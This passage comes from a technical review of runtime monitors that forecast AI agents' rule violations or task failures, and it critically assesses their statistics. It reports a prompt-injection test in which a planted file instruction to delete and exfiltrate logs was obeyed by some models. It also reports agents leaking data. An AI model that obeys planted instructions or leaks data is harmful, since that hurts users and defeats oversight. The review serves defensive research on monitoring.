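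*Stochastic Failure Prognosis of Discrete Event Systems* (Chen and Kumar, 2022) illustrates this with a five-state machine in which the event c occurs only on runs that will fail. Before c, the observer cannot tell failing runs from harmless ones with the same visible events. The chance of never failing is 50% at the start, 37.5% after a, 44% after a, b, and zero once c occurs. On the run a, b, c, a, fault, a predictor that raises an alert when this chance falls below 30% does so at c, with one event left before the fault. That is enough if the user requires one intervening event, but it counts as a miss if the user requires two. A 40% threshold would raise the alert after the first a, but it would also raise it on harmless runs that begin with a.

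Suppose 30% of the second email automaton's runs end with the raw data. Until the last step, the chance of never violating is 70% on every run, including those that end in a violation. A threshold below 0.7 therefore misses every violation, and a threshold of 0.7 or more stops every harmless run. The 70% forecast is accurate, but a supervisor cannot use it to decide which runs to stop.

The 2015 predictor required a minimum over infinitely many future horizons. The 2022 paper solves this practical problem by computing in advance the set of situations from which the chance of avoiding a fault stays above the threshold at every horizon. The monitor only has to check whether the current situation is in that set. Both methods require a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. For an AI agent, somebody has to choose the states and estimate the probabilities from logs.

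### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to do without a model altogether. Their theory concerns systems that drift slowly toward a tipping point. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) traces it to 2009 work by Scheffer and colleagues. A lake that is close to turning murky, for instance, takes longer to recover from each small disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down.

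A simple equation shows why it would be measurable. Let x be the system's distance from its normal state, and let each step carry over a fraction λ of the previous distance and add random noise of variance σ²:

x(t+1) = λx(t) + noise.

Far from the tipping point, λ might be 0.5, so only 3% of a disturbance remains after five steps. Near the tipping point, λ approaches 1. When λ is 0.9, 59% remains after five steps. The correlation between successive values of x (the lag-1 autocorrelation) equals λ, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The variance of x is σ²/(1 − λ²), which rises from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². An observer who sees both statistics rising could suspect a tipping point without knowing anything about the mechanism.

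In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a small quadrotor drone 247 times with undamaged propellers or with 10% or 15% of a blade missing. It lost control consistently at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. In 59% of comparisons between a randomly chosen measurement with 10% damage and one without damage, the damaged drone's rotor speeds had higher autocorrelation. With 15% damage, the figure was 76%. These figures are AUROCs for detecting damage, not for predicting which flights would crash. The signal is therefore a sign of deterioration, but van Beers and colleagues write that it does not directly show how far away the threshold is and that it needs a record of normal behavior for comparison.

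Boettiger and Hastings object to much of the historical evidence because researchers often looked for the signal only in systems that had collapsed. They simulated populations that die out if they fall below a critical size, and kept all conditions constant so that no population was drifting toward a tipping point. Even so, 266 populations collapsed by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common before those collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A population that falls below the critical size by chance must do so through a quick series of losses, which raises both statistics. These signals don't count as successful predictions, because most populations in the same position would have recovered.

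The same mistake is easy to make with agents. A team that examines fifty data leaks and finds that the agent's messages had become erratic before forty of them still does not know how often messages become erratic without a leak following. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with replicates, which are much easier with agents than with lakes because a team can run the same task a hundred times and score every run.

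Even a real signal may be of little use. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found the expected trends in temperature records from beehives, but the trends barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better indicator. Their simulations showed that reliable detection takes longer and denser records than beekeepers normally have. The theory also does not cover some abrupt changes, such as those caused by sudden shocks. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that systems can shift suddenly without slowing down first, and that slowing down is not always followed by a shift.

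All this makes agents an unpromising case. Many runs last only tens of steps, which is very short for estimating a trend in autocorrelation, and an instruction planted in a web page causes a sudden shock rather than a slow drift.

### Tests on language models

No published study appears to have tested critical slowing down as a warning that a tool-using agent is about to break a rule. The closest test of rule-breaking is *From Drift to Snap*, an exploratory blog post about 26 conversations with Llama-3.1-70B. In some conversations the model was told never to use contractions, and in others it faced attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. It broke its instructions in 21 conversations, and 20 of the breaks were abrupt, with no rise in the variance of its activations beforehand. But *From Drift to Snap* recorded activations only at every fifth turn, and breaks most often came around turn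 10. With only one or two measurements before a typical break, a rise in variance would have been very hard to see.

Simple statistics of a model's output also did poorly at predicting endless repetition, even though a looping model settles into a stable pattern. De Negri and colleagues tested a running measure of a model's uncertainty about its next token. On a model called Apertus, the measure separated looping responses from normal ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9999), but it gave an early warning in only about 4% of the loops.

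Other work borrows the language of tipping points to study task failure. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had agents solve simulated puzzles while keeping a written record of the state of the world. They compared that record with the true state at each step. In 71% to 78% of the collapsed runs, depending on the puzzle and the model, the record became unreliable before the agent's first invalid action, with a median lead of two steps. These percentages have the weakness that Boettiger and Hastings described, because they come only from runs that collapsed and don't show how often an agent lost track and recovered. A monitor in ordinary use would also lack the true state to compare with. The "phase transition" in the title is a sharp drop in success as puzzles get larger, not a change that builds up during one run.

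Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, tested whether pressure on an agent can be used to forecast its failure. In a puzzle where they deliberately increased the pressure, its level predicted the agent's collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. On simulated retail-service tasks, where pressure arose naturally, early signs of it predicted a later failure to earn the task's reward with an AUROC of only 0.616. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well, and combining it with the signs of pressure improved the prediction only slightly.

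## Violation probabilities from models fitted to agent logs

Several research groups have used the logs of AI agents to estimate the transition probabilities that predictors like Chen and Kumar's require.

### From logs to a forecast

Someone first chooses the facts that make up an abstract state. A program then translates each step of each logged run into a state, counts how often each state follows another, and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. In a household example from Wang and colleagues, who built ProbGuard, the agent is in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove is on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 17%.

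Suppose the email assistant's chain has three states: safe, exposed (it has read personal data) and violated. At each step, a safe assistant becomes exposed with probability 0.3, and an exposed one commits a violation with probability 0.2. Otherwise it stays where it is. Let r_h(s) be the violation probability within h steps from state s. With no steps left, r is 1 in the violated state and 0 in the other two. For longer horizons,

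r_h(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · r_(h−1)(s′),

where the sum covers all possible next states s′.

| Horizon | From safe | From exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 steps | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
| 3 steps | 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.15 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.488 |

A monitor can compute this table in advance. During a run, it only has to identify the current state and look up the number, which is much faster than having a language model judge each step.

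The calculation assumes that the monitor knows the state and that the probabilities are right. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions for autonomous vehicles and similar systems. If the state is uncertain, the monitor averages the risk across the possible states, weighted by how likely each one is. An assistant with a 30% chance of having read personal data would have a three-step risk of 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.488, or about 25%. If the probabilities are uncertain, the monitor uses a range for each and reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. If the logs only narrow an exposed assistant's risk per step to between 0.1 and 0.3, its three-step risk is between 27% and 66%, and the monitor would report 66%.

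A Markov chain also predicts the next step from the current state alone. An assistant that came across personal data by accident may be less likely to send it than one that searched for it, but this chain gives both the same risk. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two checks for this problem in models of task success. The first compares the chain's predicted times to success with the times in the logs. The second tests whether including the previous state improves the predictions enough to justify a larger model. On 15 sets of simulated logs in which the next step also depended on earlier states, the first check rejected none of the chains and the second rejected all of them. A chain can therefore predict the overall timing correctly and still be wrong about what tends to happen after a particular history.

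### ProbGuard

ProbGuard's abstract states are lists of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Because the logs may not include every possible move, Wang and colleagues smooth the counts. If the logs contain n_i moves out of state i, of which n_ij go to state j, and k_i next states are possible, the estimated probability is

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

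Moves that the designers know are impossible keep a probability of zero. Smoothing can have a large effect when there are few logs. Suppose a state has three possible successors, one of them a violation, and none of 30 logged visits to the state led to the violation. The formula still gives a violation probability of 1/33 per step, so an agent that stayed in that state for 20 steps would have a forecast risk of 46%.

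The monitor calculates the probability that the agent will keep the rule for the rest of the run and intervenes when this falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ is stricter. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. For example, one traffic rule requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. The countdown gives the time left, so the chain needs no separate record of when the light changed.

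Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and does not use a language model. They fitted each chain to 30 simulated drives, without smoothing, and measured the average warning time in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. They measured false alarms on safe drives from six other situations, such as pedestrian crossings and lane changes.

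| | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Shortest average warning | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 0.77 s |
| Median of the seven scenarios | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 15.84 s |
| Longest average warning | 15.84 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |

The paper's summary reports warnings of up to 15.84 seconds with no false alarms and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds. The longer figure comes from the setting with a 100% false-alarm rate, so it is not evidence that the monitor can predict danger. At the lowest threshold, the monitor separated dangerous drives from safe ones and gave at least six seconds' warning in four scenarios, but the average warning in the other three was under a second.

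Wang and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, which warns when a robustness margin gets small. REDriver mostly gave much less advance warning, at most 1.71 seconds in the scenario where ProbGuard's reached 38.66 seconds. But the comparison didn't hold false-alarm rates equal, and either system can warn earlier if the user accepts more false alarms.

The evidence on language models comes from an agent based on GPT-4o-mini that carried out simulated household tasks under safety rules. When an alert went off, ProbGuard either halted the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt, naming the rule, the current state and the predicted danger. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. These figures add up to 100% apart from rounding, so apparently each run either was unsafe or completed the task. The last two columns of this table are calculated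 from the paper's percentages.

| Response to an alert | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

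The strictest setting cut unsafe runs by 93.60%, but it also removed 82% of the completed ones. Because the intervention can only halt a run, the last two columns approximate recall and the false-alarm rate at each threshold. Joining the four points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.63, which the paper doesn't report. The chain's forecast separated unsafe runs from harmless ones only slightly better than chance.

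Adding a warning worked considerably better than halting. It reduced unsafe runs by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline's completions. It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the forecast. At this threshold, alerts go off in most runs, harmless or not, so most of the agents probably received a warning at some point. Wang and colleagues did not test giving the same reminder in every run regardless of the forecast. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that no study it covers has compared ProbGuard's trade-off with strict blocking on the same tasks.

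The chains were also fitted to little data. Wang and colleagues prove that with enough runs, the estimated probability of keeping a rule is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. The household chains would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for this guarantee, but the experiments used 30 per task. Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only sampling error, so it doesn't apply if the abstract state omits something that affects what the agent does next.

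### SafetyDrift

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, averaging 8.3 steps per run. Their state has three parts, and two of them can only increase, namely the sensitivity of the data the agent has touched and the power of the tools it has used. This gives the chain some memory, since an agent that read customer records ten steps ago still counts as having touched sensitive data. They fitted the chain to the five risk levels using 2,375 moves from 285 training runs.

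| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

From any of these levels, the chain eventually reaches a violation with probability 1. This follows from how Dhodapkar and Pishori designed the states: the level never goes down, each level has some chance of leading to a higher one, and "violated" is the only state the chain cannot leave. Their conclusion that every agent will violate safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough therefore depends on that design. An agent at the critical level has about a 70% chance of avoiding a violation for five more steps (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70), but less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding one for 100. Real runs end much sooner, and 171 of the 357 ended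 without a violation.

The chain has no state for a finished task, and adding one changes the probability of an eventual violation. Suppose an exposed email assistant has a 0.2 chance per step of committing a violation, a 0.3 chance of finishing harmlessly and a 0.5 chance of staying exposed. It spends two steps in the exposed state on average, so its chance of ever committing a violation is 2 × 0.2, or 40%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses chains like this, with separate final states for success and failure. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents complete their tasks and stop, and they base their monitor on the probability of a violation within five steps rather than at any time. That probability will still tend to be too high for an agent that is about to finish, because their chain leaves out the chance that the run ends first.

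The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four task types and raises an alert when the five-step violation probability passes a threshold. On 72 test runs, it had a recall of 94.7%, a false-alarm rate of 11.8% and an average lead time of 3.7 steps. A language model that judged each step separately had a recall of 52.6% and a false-alarm rate of 38.2%. Showing it the last three steps raised its recall to 57.9% and its false-alarm rate to 47.1%. The comparison somewhat favors the chain, because the rules that define its states also define what counts as a violation.

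### What the type of task already predicts

The four types of task had very different outcomes:

| Type of task | Runs | Violations | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |
| Total | 357 | 186 | 171 |

A supervisor who flagged every communication and data-handling task before it started, without looking at any run, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flagged 20 of the 171 harmless runs (11.7%). The monitor caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of harmless runs. The supervisor's figures are calculated from the counts above and were not reported by Dhodapkar and Pishori.

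The match is probably even closer than these percentages suggest. Dhodapkar and Pishori selected the test runs to have the same mix of task types and outcomes as the full set, so the supervisor's rule should catch about 36 of the 38 violating test runs and flag about 4 of the 34 harmless ones. The monitor's percentages correspond to exactly 36 and 4.

The fitted probabilities may explain this. In data-handling tasks, the five-step violation probability was between 56% and 67% from every risk level, while in the two technical task types it was below 5% from every level. At a threshold of about 0.4 to 0.5, where the paper's curve of recall against false alarms looks best, the monitor would flag every data-handling run and no technical run, whatever the agent did. This would also explain why taking the previous risk level into account left the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate exactly the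 same, even though it improved predictions of the next level from 75.3% to 81.6%.

The published recall and false-alarm rate are therefore not evidence that watching a run adds anything to knowing the type of task. The monitor may still have used the agents' actions, and it may have flagged different runs from the ones the simple rule would flag. The risk levels may help with timing, since the monitor typically raised its alert when an agent reached the mild level. They may also help to separate the 80 violating data-handling runs from the 20 harmless ones. Separate results for those runs would be the best test, because no other type of task had many of both outcomes, but the paper doesn't give them.

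Knowing the type of task helps with some decisions. For example, a company could reasonably require approval for every external email in a communication task. But the type alone can't identify which data-handling run to stop, and differences between tasks can inflate the scores of other monitors in the same way. The violation rates also may not hold in other settings, especially because the labels treated properly cleaned summaries the same as leaks.

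### A limit on the risk from any agent

A chain fitted to one agent's logs describes that agent's behavior, which may change with a new model or even a new prompt. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid this problem by assuming that the agent always chooses the worst action it is allowed to take, rather than forecasting its choices. They use the logs only to estimate what happens after each action.

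Let V_k(s) be the highest possible violation probability within k steps from state s. It is 1 in a violated state and 0 once the run has stopped safely. Otherwise,

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_(k−1)(s′).

The calculation resembles Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that it treats the agent as the opponent and assumes the agent's tools respond at random, with probabilities estimated from the logs.

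Suppose an exposed email assistant can either save its draft, which is harmless, or send it, which causes a leak 90% of the time. A chain fitted to an assistant that rarely sends might give a risk of 20% for the next step. Baheri and Wei's method gives the worst-case risk, which is 90%. It then designs a gate, called a shield, by removing permissions until the worst-case risk is below a limit that the user sets. If the shield forbids sending while the assistant is exposed, the risk falls to zero. A shield that meets the limit always exists, because the agent is always allowed to stop and hand over to a person.

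The estimated probabilities are uncertain, so the method also assumes the worst about them. For each combination of state and action, it considers all probabilities within a distance β of the estimates, where

β = √[ (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / δ ) ].

Here n is the number of logged outcomes used for that combination, k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of combinations with more than one possible outcome, and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. With 1,000 logged outcomes, 3 possible outcomes, 40 combinations and 95% confidence, β is √(0.002 × ln 4,800), or about 0.13.

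This distance adds up the errors over all outcomes, so the true probability of harm can exceed the estimate by at most half the distance, or 0.065. If an action led to harm in 2% of the logs, its true probability of harm could be as high as about 8.5%. Over ten such actions, the risk of harm is 18% at the logged rate and 59% at the upper bound. Halving β takes four times as much data.

Agent logs create a further statistical problem, because what happens early in a run affects which situations the agent meets later. Baheri and Wei deal with this by choosing a number n for each combination before looking at the logs, and using only the first n outcomes. If the logs contain fewer than n, the method assumes that any outcome on the engineer's list of possible outcomes could have any probability. It therefore treats an untried action as dangerous if the action could lead to harm. The guarantee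 no longer holds if the engineer leaves a possible outcome off the list.

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid whose true probabilities they knew. They built a shield from each of 100 simulated sets of logs, and did this for two log sizes. The true worst-case risk was below the calculated limit every time, usually by a wide margin. With 12,000 logged runs per set, the limit averaged 7.4% and the true risk averaged 0.8%.

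The second test used a simulated file system. The abstract state recorded whether the agent was in a protected directory, whether it could write files, whether it had received confirmation, and whether it had already made a destructive call. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A chain that treated the estimated probabilities as exact calculated a risk of zero and forbade nothing. An adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield, built from the same logs, stopped that agent completely while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and action.

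They then tested seven agents behind the shield, with 150 runs each. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three Qwen2.5 language models, each run at two temperatures (settings that control how random a model's choices are). In 39 of each agent's runs, the first file it read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. At 95% confidence, the average unsafe rate across the seven agents with the shield is at most 0.29%, and each agent's own rate is at most 2%.

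The shield blocked some agents more often than others. For every 100 calls carried out, it blocked about 6 proposals from the largest model, between 31 and 47 from the smaller ones, and none from the scripted agent. At temperature zero, the largest model obeyed the planted instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked runs without the shield. The shield prevented the harm by blocking 39 proposed deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. A mid-sized model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, after a refusal, it went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden command at temperature zero and never completed a task.

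V_k(s) measures distance by what could go wrong, so it doesn't show how likely a particular agent is to cause harm. The shield works without that information and can act before the final step. In the attacked runs, it blocked the deletion that came before the harmful email.

### Choosing the facts

The certificate depends on the abstract state containing everything that affects what an action will do. Baheri and Wei tested this in the file system by checking whether the previous state helped to predict the next one once the current state and action were known. They found no effect in any of the 15 combinations with enough data. After they removed the fact about confirmation, the effect appeared in 4 of 7. The test can detect a missing fact, but passing it doesn't prove that the abstract state is complete.

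A small omission can make the certificate useless. If the earlier history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the limit on the risk over T steps may rise by up to Tη/2. In the file system with all its facts, the largest measured difference was 0.08, well within what chance would produce. A real difference of that size could add 0.4 to the limit over ten steps.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) suggests how much ProbGuard depends on its hand-written facts. It applied ProbGuard's method to general agent logs without such facts, using the agent's latest type of activity as the state instead. This method's AUROC for predicting failure ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 across datasets, even with the best of 20 settings for each. The paper's own method, which also learns a model of the sequence of activities, scored 17.6 percentage points higher on average.

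*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), an early system that updates its model while the agent runs, required developers to define the model's states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step by trying out candidate facts, such as "the agent has written at least one file", and keeping those that best predict the next tool call. In a test on 1,000 simulated file-handling runs with added abnormalities, it detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. Koohestani and colleagues suspect that some of the learned states combined different patterns of behavior.

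Facts that predict the next tool may also be the wrong ones for predicting violations. For example, whether a recipient is on the approved list might not affect which tool the assistant uses next, but it determines whether the email breaks the rule.

Some important facts are also hard to establish during a run, such as whether a message contains confidential information. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, use the detector's probabilities instead of converting each one to a yes or no. In their example, an agent is about to send out text based on two messages, and a detector puts the chance that each is sensitive at 45% and 25%. Both messages pass a 50% cutoff. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. Their method calculates an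 upper limit on this combined probability that holds however the detector's errors are related, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

This calculation covers the action the agent is proposing now, so it would complement a forecast of later steps. It requires reliable error rates for the detector, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot influence those rates. Most of the language-model judges that Ray tested would not meet this condition.

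## Monitors trained to warn from partial action sequences

To build a Markov chain, someone has to choose the facts that make up its states. Several research groups avoid this by training a neural network directly on the log to learn what tends to come before a bad outcome. Most of these monitors predict task failure rather than rule-breaking.

### Learning from the final grade

A benchmark's grade covers a whole run, but a monitor has to judge prefixes. The usual solution is to choose a horizon H and give every prefix its own label. If a run has T steps, its prefix of t steps gets the label

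y(t) = 1 if the run fails and T − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

With H = 3, a failed run of 20 steps has the label 1 at steps 17 to 20 and 0 at all earlier steps. A successful run has only zeros. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run has the label 1. A network reads the steps in order and learns to output a number close to the label. The monitor raises an alert the first time this number reaches a threshold.

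A finite horizon requires the network to predict two things at once: that the run will fail, and that it is about to end.

### PrefixGuard

Huang and colleagues built their monitor, PrefixGuard, this way. A language model looks at a few sample steps from each benchmark and proposes how to extract the same fields, such as the tool, its arguments and the result, from every log. The monitor doesn't use a language model after that. It converts the text of each step into 4,096 word frequencies, weighted toward rarer words, and a small network sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 event types that it learns during training. A recurrent network, which carries a fixed-length memory from one step to the next, then updates the estimated risk of failure.

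In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It repeats several repairs, never changes the phone's network mode from 2G, and fails at step 20. The monitor, trained with H = 3, first raises an alert at step 13. This alert is wrong under the training labels because the failure is still seven steps away, but the evaluation counts it as a success with a lead of 35% of the run.

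Huang and colleagues used 62,227 runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (tasks on websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks with prepared skills) and TerminalBench (command-line work). They trained a separate monitor for each horizon and set its threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alert. In testing, between 7% and 13% did. Lead is the share of the run that remains at the first alert, averaged over all failed runs, with runs that triggered no alert counted as zero.

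| Benchmark | Average steps | Runs that fail | Recall, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | Recall, no limit | Lead, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.3 | 78% | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 15.5 | 34% | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 32.4 | 73% | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 36.9 | 68% | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

Averaged over all horizons, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench, and lead ranged from 15% to 39% of the run. The four simpler methods in the comparison had average leads of 3% to 12%, though some had higher recall. One of them, which measures how unusual a run's mix of actions is, caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but typically only one or two steps before the end. Its perfect recall there is surprising because it learned only from successful runs. The logs of failed runs may end in a recognizable way.

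WebArena is the weakest case. The May 2026 version of the paper noted that failures there show only late. The September results are consistent with this for the limited horizons, where the average lead is between 4% and 10% of the run, or less than one step. Late failures don't explain the much longer lead without a limit, which has at least two possible explanations.

The monitor could be recognizing the task. Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, so the monitor can learn which tasks usually fail and recognize them from the first few steps. TerminalBench has more than 34,000 runs of only 89 tasks. The monitor could also be recognizing the agent. The WebArena logs combine 4,425 runs from 2023 with 1,622 by newer agents using GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The older agents probably failed more often, in which case a monitor could gain a lot by recognizing which agent produced a log.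 Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure performance on unseen tasks and agents. They also don't report within-task AUROC, which would remove the advantage of recognizing the task.

A simpler network that averages word frequencies over the whole prefix, and so ignores the order of the steps, ranked prefixes at least as well as PrefixGuard's recurrent network in 15 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. The recurrent network was clearly better only at short horizons on WebArena and SkillsBench. Much of the signal is therefore in which words have appeared so far. These could be error messages, which would be a real sign of trouble, or the names of files and products that identify the task.

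Huang and colleagues also build a small automaton from the same event types, with 5 to 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon. It keeps about 91% of the recurrent network's ranking score. Its states do the same job as ProbGuard's, but nobody has to write them by hand. In one state on τ²-Bench, the chance of failure within three steps was 13.8%. The researchers then added a rule that the agent must look something up between any two changes it makes. Among runs in that state, the risk was 9.8% for those that had followed the rule and 30.8% for those that had broken it. Here rule-breaking helped predict failure, although the monitor was never trained to predict rule-breaking.

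### Weak and strong judges

A language model can also act as the monitor without being trained for the task. Huang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 200 prefixes from each benchmark and asked it for the probability that each run would fail within three steps. They scored the answers by average precision. Random guessing would score roughly the share of prefixes labeled 1.

| | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
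|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| PrefixGuard | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The judge did no better than chance on SkillsBench. But it had to predict both whether the run would fail and when it would end, and it had no past runs to learn typical lengths from. The samples are also small, with about 14 to 17 positive prefixes on each of the last three benchmarks.

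Judges look much better when asked only whether a run will eventually fail. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, tested three frontier models on this question, after tuning the prompt and rescaling the answers. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, the selected judge's best accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 78.8% for their own trained monitor. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the judge reached 96.6% and the trained monitor 94.3%. These are each method's best results regardless of timing, and the trained monitor balanced accuracy and earliness better on all five datasets. Its main advantage may be cost, since each check by GPT-5.2 cost one to three cents, 1,103 to 3,749 times as much as a check by the trained monitor.

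### When the evidence of failure appears

Baidya and colleagues also predict failure, and they first examine how early it could be visible. Three language models read completed failed runs and rated each turn's relevance to the failure from 1 to 5. The runs came from AppWorld, ALFWorld and three collections of conversations, including customer support and appointment booking. Between 4.7% and 11.3% of turns had an average rating of 4 or more, and the first such turn typically came 59% to 84% of the way through a run. People who rated 50 of the runs found the same pattern.

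These raters knew the outcome, and they could easily have overlooked a weak early sign or given too much weight to the last visible mistake. Even so, their ratings are hard to reconcile with PrefixGuard's longest leads. With no limit on the horizon, the first alert in the failed runs that PrefixGuard caught came on average 20% to 39% of the way through (derived by dividing lead by recall in the table above). The comparison is only suggestive because the benchmarks differ. But if failures on WebArena and TerminalBench resemble those on AppWorld, many of PrefixGuard's alerts come before anything a reader would identify as a cause of the failure, as one would expect if the monitor were detecting a difficult task or a weak agent.

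The monitor that Baidya and colleagues built tries to find the few important turns without anyone labeling them. During training, one network gives each turn k a risk score s(k) and another gives it a weight π(k), with the weights adding up to 1. The predicted risk for the run is

r = Σ π(k) · s(k).

Suppose nine turns out of ten have a risk score of 0.1 and one has a score of 0.9. With equal weights, the run's risk r is 0.18, but if the high-risk turn gets a weight of 0.8, r is 0.74. Training compares r only with the final grade, so the networks can match the grades of failed runs by learning which turns to weight heavily. Those weights depend on the complete run, so another network learns to estimate them from the prefix. The monitor combines the largest contributions so far with an ordinary prefix predictor. With the same simple threshold rule, this combination raised the best accuracy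 from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld, from 92.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld, and from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer support.

A fixed threshold is a crude way to decide when to stop waiting. The paper's stopping rule, called α-STOP, is a small network that decides after each turn whether to raise an alert or continue. Its training objective is

α × (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay).

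The user chooses α between 0 and 1. A high value generally makes the monitor wait for more evidence, and a low value makes it act sooner. The network trains on many values of α, so the user can change it without retraining. On AppWorld, the stopping rule's best accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 76.8% for the threshold rule. On ALFWorld, the two rules were almost equally accurate, but the stopping rule balanced accuracy and earliness slightly better.

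The objective penalizes missed failures and false alarms equally, which is awkward for preventing violations. A company worried about data leaks would probably weight them differently, and would then have to retrain the stopping rule. Baidya and colleagues did not test their monitor on agents built on models absent from the training data.

### Asking the agent how confident it is

Another possible warning sign is the agent's own uncertainty. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on research tasks, where an agent searches the web to answer a difficult question and fails if its answer is wrong. Five models worked on three sets of questions and stated their confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step. The researchers also measured how uncertain each model was about its next word.

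At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure averaged above 0.60. Combining several measures in a trained classifier did not help. When confidence below 80 at the halfway point was used to predict failure, 68% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

The paper's explanation is that agents often change direction. In one example, an agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It tried several searches, and its confidence fell from 70 to 55. It then combined the clues in a new search, found the right person and finished with a confidence of 95. An alert based on the falling confidence would have interrupted a run that was about to succeed. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three sets for these agents, they explicitly changed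 direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average.

Confidence became more informative after the last change. On the hardest BrowseComp questions, its AUROC was 0.49 one step before that change and 0.74 five steps after it. Some of the rise may be because the agent was closer to the answer, and a monitor can't identify the last change during a live run.

The wording of the question may matter too. In the main experiment, the agent rated its confidence that the current step would find useful information, rather than that it would eventually answer correctly. But when Li and colleagues asked one model about the final answer, early predictions were still weak.

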